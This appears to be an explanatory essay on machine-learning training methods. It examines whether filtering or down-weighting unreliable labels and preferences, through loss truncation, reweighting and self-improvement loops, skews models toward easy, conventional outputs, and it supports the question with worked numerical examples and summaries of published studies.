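# Does ignoring unreliable feedback bias AI models toward easy, conventional behavior?

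## Unreliable feedback and the ways training can ignore it

In machine learning, feedback is any training signal that indicates which outputs are right or better. It can be a label on a photograph, a reference answer to an exam question, a person's preference between two replies, or a numerical reward. Some of it is usually wrong, because labelers get tired, answer keys contain mistakes, and people who compare two long technical replies sometimes pick the worse one. Neural networks can learn wrong labels along with right ones, so many training methods use a filter, which is a rule meant to find untrustworthy feedback and either drop it or give it less weight.

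Filters identify unreliable feedback by indirect signs, such as a large gap between the model's prediction and the label. A correct answer to a very hard question can show the same signs as a wrong answer to an easy one, and so can a correct label on a rarely seen object or a good but unusual solution. If filters remove too many of these examples, the trained model may do well on familiar tasks but badly on others, or fall back on conventional answers.

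### From feedback to a changed model

When a model trains on a photograph labeled "ambulance", it computes a probability for each possible label. The loss measures how badly that prediction fits the feedback, which here is the label "ambulance". A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that label. This is about 0.1 if the probability was 90%, and about 4.6 if it was 1%. The training software then calculates how a small change in each of the model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) would alter the loss, and shifts them all slightly in the direction that lowers it.

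*Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) describes training as minimizing a weighted sum of losses, Σ wᵢ fᵢ(θ), where θ is the parameters, fᵢ(θ) is the loss on example i, and wᵢ is the weight of that example. Ordinary training gives every example the same weight. A filter lowers some weights, and an example with weight zero has no effect on the update.

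*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the extra step used to train language models on preferences. A second model, the reward model, gives each reply a score. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first reply. The reward model's loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's choice. If the reward model scores reply A two points above reply B, the loss is 0.13 when the labeler chose A and 2.13 when the labeler chose B. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. A shorter method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

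A pair may have a loss of 2.13 because the labeler made a mistake, or because the labeler was right and the reward model was wrong. The loss is the same in both cases, but in the second the model has a lot to learn from the pair.

### Where feedback fails

Annotators misjudge a model's output because of knowledge gaps, limited resources and cognitive biases, according to *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper. All of these matter more when the output is hard to judge, as it is in AI safety research. Nobody has an answer key for whether a proposed experiment is worth running, so anyone training or testing a model on that judgment has to rely on people's opinions.

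*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected such opinions from ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. They scored 135 model-written proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. From the revised scores, *TASTE* kept only judgments that a researcher held with strong confidence, and only pairs of proposals at least two points apart. It also capped how often one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. On these, the best model tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choices 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for human experts. Most of the other models scored near chance.

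The margins of error are wide, about ten points either way for each model, and the human figure depends on the method. On the 50 pairs that a single other researcher could check, agreement was 83%. Still, the result gives a sense of how reliable feedback on such work would be. If Fable 5 labeled these pairs for training, two in five labels would contradict the experts. A second human expert would contradict the first on nearly one pair in four, even though the two-point rule had already removed the close calls. Among proposals for the same prompt, that rule raised agreement from 68% to 83% and cut the number of pairs Baig and colleagues could use from 58 to 18.

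Written answer keys contain errors too. Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used test of 2,500 very difficult questions across many subjects. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check every item, with models as a cross-check. They passed 668 items unchanged and corrected 1,143. They could not settle the other 689 with the expertise and evidence they had. On items with a faulty question or answer, the corrections raised models' accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points, so models had been losing marks because of errors in the original exam.

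Harder problems do not always have more errors, though. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42% of a benchmark's expert-vetted mathematics problems. By the counts in its changelog, the errors affected 128 of 300 problems in the three easier tiers (43%) and 19 of 50 in the hardest (38%). Epoch AI repaired most of the faulty problems in every tier. It removed a far larger share of them in the hardest tier (7 of 19, or 37%) than in the others (5 of 128, or 4%), though the numbers are small.

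### Random errors and errors that depend on the example

Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23%, the two had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. A misreading might as easily have happened with another proposal, but the other two causes depend on the particular proposal, and a second careful reading will not remove them.

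Research on wrong labels, or "label noise", makes a similar distinction. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) gives the usual definitions. Under symmetric noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong. Under class-conditional noise, the chance depends on the true class. For example, photographs of wolves may be mislabeled more often than photographs of zebras, but every wolf photograph is equally likely to be mislabeled. Under instance-dependent noise, the chance varies from one example to the next and can depend on the example's difficulty. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is more likely to be mislabeled than a clear one. In some of the mathematical models in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026), the error rate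 can rise toward one half near the boundary between two classes, where a label is hardly better than a guess.

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) argues that example-dependent noise is the more realistic assumption for real annotation errors. Xu and colleagues likewise criticize earlier preference-learning methods for assuming that labels flip at a fixed rate regardless of content. They note that longer replies put more strain on the labeler and may lead to more mistakes.

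Filters can remove random errors more easily than errors that depend on the example. Random errors are spread over the whole dataset, so most of them fall on ordinary examples. A model that has learned the ordinary pattern gives those wrong labels a high loss, which lets a filter find them. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) rates random human errors as probably easy to fix and errors on hard examples as harder. When errors depend on the example, the wrong labels are concentrated on hard cases such as blurry X-rays. The model is unsure about all blurry X-rays, so their correct labels also get a higher loss, and loss no longer cleanly separates correct labels from wrong ones. An experiment that randomly flips labels in clean data therefore tests a filter on the easier kind of error.

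### What a filter does, and what it goes by

Training can respond to doubtful feedback by dropping the example, down-weighting it, or abstaining. Dropping is the simplest. Loss truncation, a method for text generation, does this by discarding the examples with the highest loss. Abstaining means declining to give a label, an answer or a training signal when uncertainty is too high, and it can happen before any feedback exists. For example, the 2024 workshop paper lists a proposal to ask annotators only questions they can easily answer, which keeps hard questions out of the data without a filter.

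Training can down-weight unreliable feedback by degrees, as in the method of Xu and colleagues, which estimates the probability ε that each preference pair's label was flipped. If p is the model's probability that the recorded preference is the true one, the probability of that record becomes (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), and training uses this in place of p. At ε = 0.5 the pair has no influence, and above 0.5 training pushes toward the opposite choice. At ε = 0.1, a pair that fits the model's current preference (p = 0.9) keeps 88% of the influence it would have in ordinary DPO, while a pair that contradicts it (p = 0.1) keeps 44%. The estimate of ε depends partly on how improbable the two replies are under the model, on the ground that people often find improbable text hard to follow. But an improbable reply may also be good and merely unusual.

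The usual signs of unreliability are high loss, low confidence and disagreement. Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its own answer, or a proxy for that probability. Majority-vote rewards use agreement among a model's own attempts as the proxy, and treat the answer most attempts reach as correct. Disagreement can be between labelers, between models, or between a labeler and a model.

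These signs carry information. Zhai and colleagues found a strong association between models' confidence and faults in the exam's questions or answers. Human confidence was also informative in *TASTE*, mainly after discussion. Strong-confidence judgments reached 59% agreement before discussion and 68% after.

High loss can be a sign of a wrong label or a rare class, depending on the data. Ren and colleagues pointed out that methods for noisy labels prefer low-loss examples, which are more likely to be correctly labeled, while methods for rare classes prefer high-loss examples, which are more likely to belong to the minority class. A dataset with both wrong labels and rare classes breaks the assumptions of both kinds of method. They proposed using a small set of trusted examples to decide how much weight to give each training example.

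### Hard, rare, unconventional and high-stakes cases

The worry about filters tends to run together several kinds of case that can come apart.

A hard example is one that the model, or the person judging it, often gets wrong. A blurry X-ray is hard even if a hospital has thousands like it. A rare example has few others of its kind in the data. Ren and colleagues mention emergency vehicles in driving footage, where nearly everything on the road is a standard car. An ambulance is rare in that footage but easy for a person to recognize.

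An unconventional answer is a valid answer that is uncommon in the data or improbable under the current model, though the question may be ordinary. For example, a student might prove a textbook geometry theorem with complex numbers when nearly everyone else draws extra lines. Zhai and colleagues warn that flawed test items can penalize models for valid answers that the item's writer did not anticipate. A reward that relies on a similar answer key would penalize them too.

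A high-stakes case is one in which an error does unusually serious harm, and it may be easy and common. Red traffic lights appear in driving footage all the time, and any decent model recognizes them, yet missing one can kill someone. A filter based on loss would keep nearly every correctly labeled red light, because the loss on them is low. Evidence that a filter discards rare examples is therefore not enough to show that it discards dangerous ones. But loss, confidence and disagreement don't measure how harmful an error would be, so a filter that uses only these will discard a high-stakes example as readily as a trivial one with the same score. Some cases are rare, hard and high-stakes at once, such as an ambulance at night in heavy rain.

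### Three claims to test

Whether ignoring unreliable feedback biases models toward easy, conventional behavior comes down to three claims, which need different evidence:

1. The filter drops correct examples of these kinds more often than it drops other correct examples.
2. The trained model then does worse on such cases, or answers more conventionally, than it would have done without the filter.
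3. Some other use of the same data would have done better.

Testing the first claim requires gold labels, which come from a source trusted enough to check the others against. Researchers can use them to count false discards (examples with correct feedback that the filter drops) and compare retention rates (the share of each kind of example that the filter keeps). For example, a dataset might contain 900 clear X-rays with 5% wrong labels and 100 blurry ones with 30% wrong labels. A filter might remove 90% of the wrongly labeled images in each group, but also 2% of the correctly labeled clear images and 40% of the correctly labeled blurry ones. The first claim would then be true, because blurry images would fall from 7.6% to 4.8% of the correctly labeled examples.

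The second claim does not follow. Before filtering, the model had 100 blurry X-rays with 70% of the labels right. Afterward it has 45, with 93% right. It may learn more or less from the smaller, cleaner set than from the full one, and the only way to find out is to train on each and compare. The case for filtering can be strong. Xu and colleagues cite a finding that a 10% increase in flipped preferences can lower alignment performance by 30%, measured by how often the model's replies win comparisons. The rest of the training also has to be the same in both runs, because in reinforcement learning from preferences, the penalty for moving away from the starting model can by itself keep answers close to what the model already tended to produce.

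The third claim compares dropping the doubtful examples with other ways of treating them, such as relabeling them, sending them to a specialist or giving them less weight. A doubtful label is seldom worthless. With two classes, it still carries information about the truth as long as the two error rates, one for each true class, add up to less than one. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* states this condition for each individual example. If the blurry X-rays have a 30% error rate in both directions, the sum is 0.6, so dropping them discards some information. A study that compares a filter only with training on everything cannot show whether a practical method could recover that information.

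## How a filter changes what the model learns from

Filtering changes the makeup of the training data as well as its size. Let p(x, y) be the probability that an input x turns up in the data with the answer y, and let w(x, y) be the chance that the filter keeps such a pair. After filtering, the pair's share of the data is

q(x, y) = w(x, y) p(x, y) / Z,

where Z is the fraction of all examples that the filter keeps. Any kind of example with a retention rate below Z shrinks as a share of the data, and any kind with a rate above Z grows. If a filter keeps 80% of all driving photographs but only 40% of those with ambulances, the ambulances' share halves.

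Econometricians call this problem sample selection bias. They met it in surveys, where the people who choose to respond differ from those who don't. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) describes a correction that divides each kept example's weight by its chance of being kept, which recovers the original distribution. This works only if every kind of example has some chance of being kept, because reweighting can't restore a kind that the filter always drops.

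The formula also covers down-weighting, with w as the weight. An example the filter keeps half the time adds as much to the average loss as one it always keeps at half weight.

### Filters that depend only on the input

Some filters use the input alone. A hospital might discard blurry X-rays before any doctor labels them, for example. The chance of keeping an example is then w(x), the same for every answer to x, and it cancels out when the answers to one input are compared:

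q(y | x) = w(x) p(x) p(y | x) / [w(x) p(x)] = p(y | x).

The model trains on fewer blurry X-rays, but the labels on the remaining ones are wrong as often as before. If 30% of the labels on blurry images were mistakes, 30% still are. The overall error rate falls only because blurry images make up less of the data.

With unlimited data, this may do no damage. In *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, Zadrozny (2004) distinguished "local" learning methods, whose predictions come to depend only on p(y | x) as the data grows, from "global" ones, whose predictions also depend on how common each input is. In one experiment, people under 30 were nine times as likely as older people to enter the training set, while the test set kept its original mix. Logistic regression, a local method, did worse with the skewed data at first, but the gap narrowed as the training set grew.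 For a support vector machine, a global method, the gap stayed about the same. The error rate of naive Bayes, another global method, rose with more of the skewed data.

Real training sets are finite, and Zadrozny notes that estimates are less precise for inputs that the filter rarely keeps. The random error in an estimated proportion shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so losing half the examples of one kind makes that error about 41% larger.

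Limited capacity is a separate problem. A model too simple to fit all its data has to make errors somewhere, and where it makes them depends on the mix of examples. As an extreme illustration, take a model that outputs the same number for every input, when the right number is 0 for routine cases and 10 for hard ones. Minimizing the squared error makes the model output the average, which is 2 if a fifth of the data is hard and 1 if a tenth is. Halving the share of hard cases therefore moves the model further from the right answer on those cases, even though every label is correct.

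Large neural networks can often fit every training example, so they may not face this trade-off. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs while giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, networks with very different weights made similar predictions. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports a similar early effect on the same image collection. Dropping examples had a more lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the networks favored the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not fix this.

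The effect of down-weighting takes a long time to fade, so it may offer less of a safety advantage over dropping examples than it seems to. People usually fine-tune BERT, a language model, for three or four passes through the data, but under the most extreme weights it needed more than 100 before its predictions settled. L2 regularization, a common penalty on large parameters, also preserved some of the effect. A low weight therefore probably still matters in ordinary fine-tuning. If training continues until the weights stop mattering, the network will have fitted the down-weighted examples with wrong labels as well as the hard ones.

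### Filters that depend on the answer

Most of the filters at issue here depend on the answer too. Two copies of a wolf photograph, one labeled "wolf" and the other "dog", have different losses, so a loss filter may keep one and drop the other. For two answers A and B to the same input, the formula becomes

q(A | x) / q(B | x) = [w(x, A) / w(x, B)] × [p(A | x) / p(B | x)].

The filter multiplies the odds between the answers by the ratio of their retention rates. *How to be fair?* (2024) proves a relation of this form for datasets that are more likely to record one outcome than another for members of a social group. More data only makes the model learn the altered odds more precisely. Zadrozny writes that when selection depends on both input and answer, the true relation between them cannot be learned from the selected examples without further information about what controlled the selection.

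Changing the mix of right and wrong labels is also how a filter does its job. Suppose that 70% of the labels on blurry X-rays are right, and that the filter keeps half of the right ones and a fifth of the wrong ones. The share of right labels then rises to about 85%. A filter that looked only at the X-rays, and not at their labels, could not have made this improvement.

The filter's effect depends on whether it keeps correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, Gui, Wang and Tian (2021) proved that loss separates correct labels from wrong ones under certain conditions. The noise must be class-conditional, meaning that the chance of each wrong label depends only on the input's true class. This rules out errors that cluster on hard inputs such as blurry X-rays. In a set of animal photos, "wolf" must also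 be the most common label for wolves, and wolves must receive it at a higher rate than any other animal does. A model that fits this noisy data as well as possible then has a lower loss on wolves labeled "wolf" than on other animals labeled "wolf".

The theorem compares only examples with the same label. An example correctly labeled "wolf" may have a higher loss than one wrongly labeled "zebra", so a single cutoff for all classes can remove a larger share of one class than another. Gui and colleagues therefore recommend selecting examples class by class.

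### A thousand examples

A made-up dataset shows both effects together. Of its 1,000 examples, 800 are routine, with 5% of their labels wrong, and 200 are hard, with 30% of their labels wrong. The filter keeps 95% of the correctly labeled routine examples, 50% of the correctly labeled hard ones, and 20% of all mislabeled examples.

| | Before filtering | After this filter | After a perfect filter |
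|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, correct label | 760 | 722 | 760 |
| Routine, wrong label | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| Hard, correct label | 140 | 70 | 140 |
| Hard, wrong label | 60 | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 812 | 900 |
| Share of labels that are wrong | 10% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Share of examples that are hard | 20% | 10.1% | 15.6% |

The filter cuts label errors by three quarters, so it is good by the usual measure. It also lowers the error rate on hard examples from 30% to about 15%. But it discards 70 of the 140 correct hard examples and halves the share of hard examples in the data.

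A filter that removed every wrong label and no correct ones would still have reduced the hard share to 15.6%, because the wrong labels were concentrated among the hard examples. A drop in the hard share is therefore weaker evidence of false discards than a difference in the share of correct examples kept, here 95% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Researchers have measured such losses of correct examples for rare classes in real image datasets.

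"Self-improvement" training for mathematics uses something close to the perfect filter. The model attempts each problem several times, and the training software keeps the attempts whose final answer matches a reference answer. It then trains a new model on those attempts and repeats the process. A problem that the model solves in all eight of its attempts supplies eight examples, a problem solved once supplies one, and a problem never solved supplies none. Easy problems therefore come to dominate the training data, even if the check never rejects a correct final answer.

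*Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (Guo, Xi and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 7,980 mathematics problems with images. The original data was balanced across five levels of difficulty, but the easiest level made up 51.1% of the model's own correct solutions and the hardest was almost absent. Over five rounds, problems the model always solved took up a growing share of the data and displaced problems it solved a quarter of the time. Responses to the hardest problems also became 56.5% shorter, and ended up shorter than responses to the easy ones.

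The training still helped a great deal. With eight attempts per problem, one model's average score on three benchmarks rose from 31.2 to 41.0. Repeating the scarcer solutions until every solved problem appeared equally often raised it to 42.8. Repetition adds no new solutions but makes training longer, which could explain part of the gain. Another version kept at most four solutions per problem and scored 41.8 despite training on less data. The skew seems to have lowered scores in this experiment, but by much less than training on checked solutions raised them.

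Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, found a similar pattern in text-only mathematics. The models' correct solutions came disproportionately from easier problems, and they were shorter and used more predictable text than the original solutions. With only one or two attempts per problem, three of the models performed worse after self-improvement than after training on the original data. Adding a reference solution for each problem the model had failed to solve improved the results. Those solutions contained information that the model's own attempts lacked, so the gain is stronger evidence that the missing examples are useful than that an uneven mix of easy and hard problems is harmful.

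### How a common answer takes over

The odds formula works the same way when both answers are valid. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 70% of the correct proofs of a geometry theorem draw extra lines and 30% use complex numbers. A filter that favors familiar-looking text keeps 95% of the first kind and 40% of the second. This multiplies the odds of the common proof by 0.95/0.40, or 2.375, and raises its share from 70% to about 85%. For the blurry X-rays, nearly the same ratio raised the share of correct labels from 70% to 85%. The filtered data doesn't show whether the filter removed mistakes or a minority of good answers.

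Suppose a model trained on the filtered proofs reproduces their proportions exactly, and its output, filtered the same way, becomes the next model's training data. After n rounds, the odds in favor of the common proof are (7/3) × 2.375ⁿ. Its share is about 85% after one round, 93% after two and 97% after three. Proofs with complex numbers fall from 30% of the data to about 3%, though all of them were valid and the filter always kept 40% of them. If each round had filtered the original proofs instead, the common proof's share would have stayed at about 85%.

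Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their setup, a model generates several candidates, a person or a reward model picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. With very many candidates, each round multiplies an answer's share by e^r, where r is its reward, and then rescales the shares to add up to one. Over many rounds, only the answers with the highest reward remain. The result after t rounds is the same as that of reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength 1/t for moving away from the starting model, so adding rounds is equivalent to weakening the penalty.

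They also ran the loop on small images from ten classes. Each round, the model generated 50,000 images and the selection kept 2,500, favoring those that a separate classifier was confident about. The classifier's typical confidence varied by class, and the class proportions drifted steadily apart, even though the rule did not explicitly favor any class. When two thirds of the training mix was real images, the classes stayed roughly equal, and average confidence still rose for a while before leveling off.

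Human preferences can also cause unequal retention rates. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators tend to prefer responses to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the responses are matched on correctness. A reward model that learned those preferences perfectly would pass on the same bias.

Constant retention rates are a simplification. A filter based on the model's own confidence would probably keep a smaller share of the unusual proofs as they became rarer, which would speed up the shift. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops the assumption of constant rates for human selection by letting users' preferences change along with the model.

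Repeated training can also narrow a model's output without any filter. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes how models that train on their own output come to over-represent common patterns and lose rare ones, sometimes within a few rounds. An unfiltered run used for comparison therefore needs the same number of rounds as the filtered one.

Fresh data limits the shift. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) analyzes a loop in which a fixed fraction α of each round's data is fresh, meaning it comes from an unchanging reference source. If people choose among K candidates, the loop is guaranteed to settle on one stable mix when α is above (K − 1)/K, which is half for two candidates and three quarters for four. What happens below that threshold is an open question when K is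 finite.

Their equations for unlimited candidates require much less fresh data, and they apply directly to the proof example. The common proof's share settles at about 80% if half of each round's data is original, unfiltered proofs, and at about 95% if only a tenth is. Both shares are above the original 70%, but the unusual proof does not disappear.

### When no harmful bias follows

The clearest harmless case is a filter that keeps every example with the same probability, which only makes the dataset smaller. A filter that selects examples by their inputs alone is also harmless if enough examples of every kind remain and the model can fit them all. For example, dropping half of a set of one million near-identical photographs of an empty highway should do no damage.

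A filter that depends on the answer can be harmless, or clearly useful, if it keeps all valid answers to a question at the same rate and wrong answers at a lower one. In the loop that Ferbach and colleagues studied, answers tied for the highest reward keep their original proportions relative to each other. The unusual proof in the example disappears only because the filter keeps it less often than another equally good proof.

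Unequal rates may not matter either if the model has to give one answer. A classifier that picks the most likely label makes the same choice whether that label's probability is 85% or 70%. But the choice can change when the probabilities are closer. If 60% of the examples have the right answer, and the filter keeps 40% of those but 95% of the examples with the wrong answer, the right answer's share falls to 39% and the classifier picks the wrong one.

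Less variety is sometimes an improvement. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models' answers vary more than those in the target data, and that ordinary fine-tuning can bring the variety closer to the target whether it starts too high or too low. A filter that reduces variety might help a model whose answers vary too much, although the experiments did not test filters.

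Whether filtering makes the mix of examples worse also depends on the cases the model will meet. The 1,000 examples were 20% hard before filtering, but if only 10% of the cases the model will meet are hard, the filtered mix is a closer match. Ren and colleagues argue that correcting a biased training set is ill-defined until someone specifies an unbiased test set. Even a mix with too few hard cases may do little harm if what the model learns from routine cases also applies to hard ones.

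### Why accuracy can hide the harm

Accuracy counts every error equally. Cortes and colleagues define the goal of training more broadly, as a low expected loss over the true distribution of cases, where the loss can differ from one error to another. One measure can improve while the other gets worse.

Suppose one model has learned from all the data and another from the filtered data, and both are given 1,000 new cases, of which 800 are routine and 200 hard. These figures are invented, and so is the assumption that filtering helps with routine cases and hurts with hard ones.

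| | All data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 800 routine cases | 64 | 32 |
| Errors on 200 hard cases | 40 | 52 |
| Accuracy | 89.6% | 91.6% |
| Total harm if a hard error costs 10 and a routine error 1 | 464 | 552 |
| Total harm if a routine error costs 10 and a hard error 1 | 680 | 372 |

Filtering raises accuracy by two points, but if errors on hard cases are ten times as harmful as routine errors, it raises total harm by 19%. The filtered model makes 32 fewer routine errors and 12 more hard ones, so it does more harm overall whenever a hard error is more than about 2.7 times (32/12) as harmful as a routine one. If routine errors are instead ten times as harmful as hard ones, as with red traffic lights, the same filter cuts total harm by almost half.

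If the test set went through the same filter, the result would look even better. Hard cases would fall to about a tenth of the test, so the filtered model would score roughly 94%, and its extra errors on those cases would count half as much in the average.

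## Dropping high-loss examples in text generation

Loss truncation, proposed in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020), brought the idea of dropping high-loss examples to text generation tasks such as writing headlines. The training data for that task pairs each article with a reference headline written by a person. Filters for image classifiers work similarly, but a photograph usually has one right label, while an article can have many good headlines. A headline's high loss may mean that it is false, or only that its writer put things in an unexpected way.

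### Why log loss follows bad references

Ordinary training minimizes log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives each reference, which has no upper limit. A reference with a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of 6.9, one in a million has a loss of 13.8, and a probability of zero makes the loss infinite. To keep the average loss low, a model has to give some probability to every reference, however bad. Kang and Hashimoto illustrate this by fitting a single bell curve to data with a valid cluster around zero and some invalid points far to the right. Minimizing log loss puts the curve's peak at about 3, where there is hardly any data. In the same way, if many headlines mention a day that the article doesn't give, the model learns to invent days.

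They preferred total variation distance, a measure that a few bad references can't dominate. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs, and it runs from 0, when nobody could tell the model's texts from human ones, to 1. If a model reproduces 98% of human headlines perfectly and gives the other 2% no probability, its log loss is infinite but its total variation distance is 0.02.

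This distance is hard to minimize directly, so Kang and Hashimoto bounded it with the log loss on part of the data. Let p_ref be the distribution of human texts, p̂ the model's distribution, and p_t what remains of p_ref after removing a fraction c. Removing that fraction moves the distribution by at most c. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, puts the distance between p_t and p̂ at no more than √(KL/2), where KL is the amount by which the model's log loss on p_t exceeds the lowest possible value. Adding the two distances gives

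TV(p̂, p_ref) ≤ √(KL/2) + c.

The published bound is a looser version, TV² ≤ KL/2 + 2c + c². TV² can't exceed 1, but the right-hand side does when c is above about 0.41, so the bound gives no information about the main experiment, which uses c = 0.6.

Both versions hold regardless of what the removed fraction contains. If valid but unusual headlines make up 3% of the data, losing all of them would add at most 0.03 to a model's total variation distance but would make its log loss infinite. The sensitivity of log loss leads a model to learn errors in the data, but it also keeps rare valid outputs in the model. Truncation weakens both effects.

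### The algorithm

The bound doesn't indicate which examples to remove. As a heuristic, Kang and Hashimoto remove those with the highest loss:

1. Train on everything with the ordinary log loss. Losses are uninformative at first, and a headline with an invented fact can still teach the model to write fluently.
2. Estimate the 1 − c quantile of the losses, which is the cutoff that a fraction c of examples exceed. The estimate uses the last 10,000 examples and is refreshed every 10,000.
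3. Continue training, but skip every example whose loss is above the cutoff.

In the headline-generation experiment, the model trained for 100,000 updates on the full data and then 100,000 on the truncated data, so the dropped headlines still influenced the first half of training. The cutoff is relative, so the filter drops the same fraction of a flawless dataset as of a bad one. Kang and Hashimoto (2020) released their code as *loss_dropper*, which averages the loss over each text before applying the cutoff. Otherwise, long texts would tend to have higher losses just for being long.

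### The headline study

The experiment used Gigaword, a collection of news headlines, with the opening of each article as the model's input. Kang and Hashimoto checked 300 headlines by hand and found that 35% contained facts missing from that input. High loss was a useful sign of this problem. Headlines with unsupported facts had a mean loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for supported headlines, and they made up more than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40.

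However, a headline can be true even if the input doesn't support it. In one of the paper's examples, an article opens with Donna Shalala "sporting a mustache to promote public health", and its headline is "Milk on Her Lip Shalala Raises Eyebrows". The input doesn't mention milk, so a model that learned from this pair might learn to make things up. That is a good reason to drop the pair, but the headline is also an unconventional one that a human editor chose to print.

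To compare methods, crowd workers rated how typical each headline looked. A classifier then used these ratings and the model's probabilities to try to tell human headlines from generated ones. An overall score of 1 means that the classifier could only guess. Other workers rated how much of a headline's information appeared in the article.

| | Overall score | Quality | Diversity | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
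| Ordinary training | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 2.96 |
| Loss truncation | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.88 | not rated |
| Loss truncation with rejection sampling | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 3.79 |
| Ordinary training with beam search | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 3.51 |
| Human headlines | – | – | – | 3.63 |

Truncation alone raised quality by 0.12 and lowered diversity by 0.10. Kang and Hashimoto don't consider this loss substantial, and it is small compared with the loss from beam search, a common method that looks for high-probability text. But the loss offset most of the gain in quality, so the overall score rose by only 0.03.

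Truncation combined with rejection sampling received a factuality rating of 3.79, above the 3.63 for human-written headlines. Rejection sampling generates many headlines and picks one at random from the tenth with the lowest loss, which cut diversity to 0.12. The study includes no rating for an ordinary model with rejection sampling, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from truncation. Kang and Hashimoto attributed the result to a bias toward "easily predicted (and likely factually accurate) titles", which they considered an advantage for factual headlines.

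### How many supported headlines the filter drops

The algorithm defines c as the fraction to drop, so at c = 0.6 the filter drops 60 of every 100 headlines. About 35 of the 100 have unsupported facts. Even if all of those had higher loss than every supported headline, at least 25 of the 60 dropped headlines would be supported, or 38% of all supported headlines. The true number should be higher, because the two groups' losses overlap. Sampling error could lower the minimum of 25 to about 20.

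An appendix gives some reason for caution about reading c as the fraction of examples dropped. On a second task, generating restaurant descriptions, the score rises from 0.69 at c = 0.5 to 0.72 at c = 0.9. On this reading, training on the most predictable tenth of the data appears to work best. That is possible because the model first trains on all the data, but the result would also make sense if c were the fraction kept. In that case, the headline filter would have dropped 40 of every 100 headlines, including at least 5 that were supported.

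Either figure means that the filter drops some supported headlines. Because it drops high-loss examples, these headlines are harder for the model to predict than the supported ones it keeps. This doesn't show a bias against unconventional headlines, because a supported headline can have a high loss for other reasons, such as a rare name. Kang and Hashimoto didn't sort the supported headlines by kind. The count also doesn't show that the model lost anything, since it had already trained on all of them.

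### Effects on later summaries

Later studies measured copying from the source, one kind of conventional output. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) asked annotators whether generated headlines were faithful to their articles. On Gigaword, loss truncation raised the share of faithful headlines from 83.3% to 87.2%, and the share of words copied from the article from 76.1% to 79.6%. Because a model can become more faithful by copying more, they trained ordinary models on references with different amounts of copying as controls. At the same level of copying, loss truncation was slightly less faithful than the controls, and they concluded that copying explained most of the faithfulness gains from such methods.

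Their Gigaword figures support a milder conclusion. A straight line between the two nearest controls predicts a faithfulness score of 87.8% at the truncated model's level of copying, 0.6 points above that model's actual score. The ordinary model falls 3.8 points below the same line. Truncation therefore seems to have improved faithfulness by more than extra copying would explain, though each score rests on only 200 outputs. On how-to articles, the gain was only 0.9 points, and copying could explain much of it.

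Cao, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization*, varied the fraction of examples dropped on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Dropping 30% of examples lowered the share of summary words not found in the article from 27.9% to 26.8%, and dropping 70% lowered it to 26.6%. An automatic checker's factuality score rose from 34.6% to 36.4% with 30% dropped and 38.8% with 70% dropped. An earlier variant that drops individual tokens (words or pieces of words) had a stronger effect. Dropping 70% of tokens lowered the share of new words to 24.0%, and the summaries matched the human ones much less closely.

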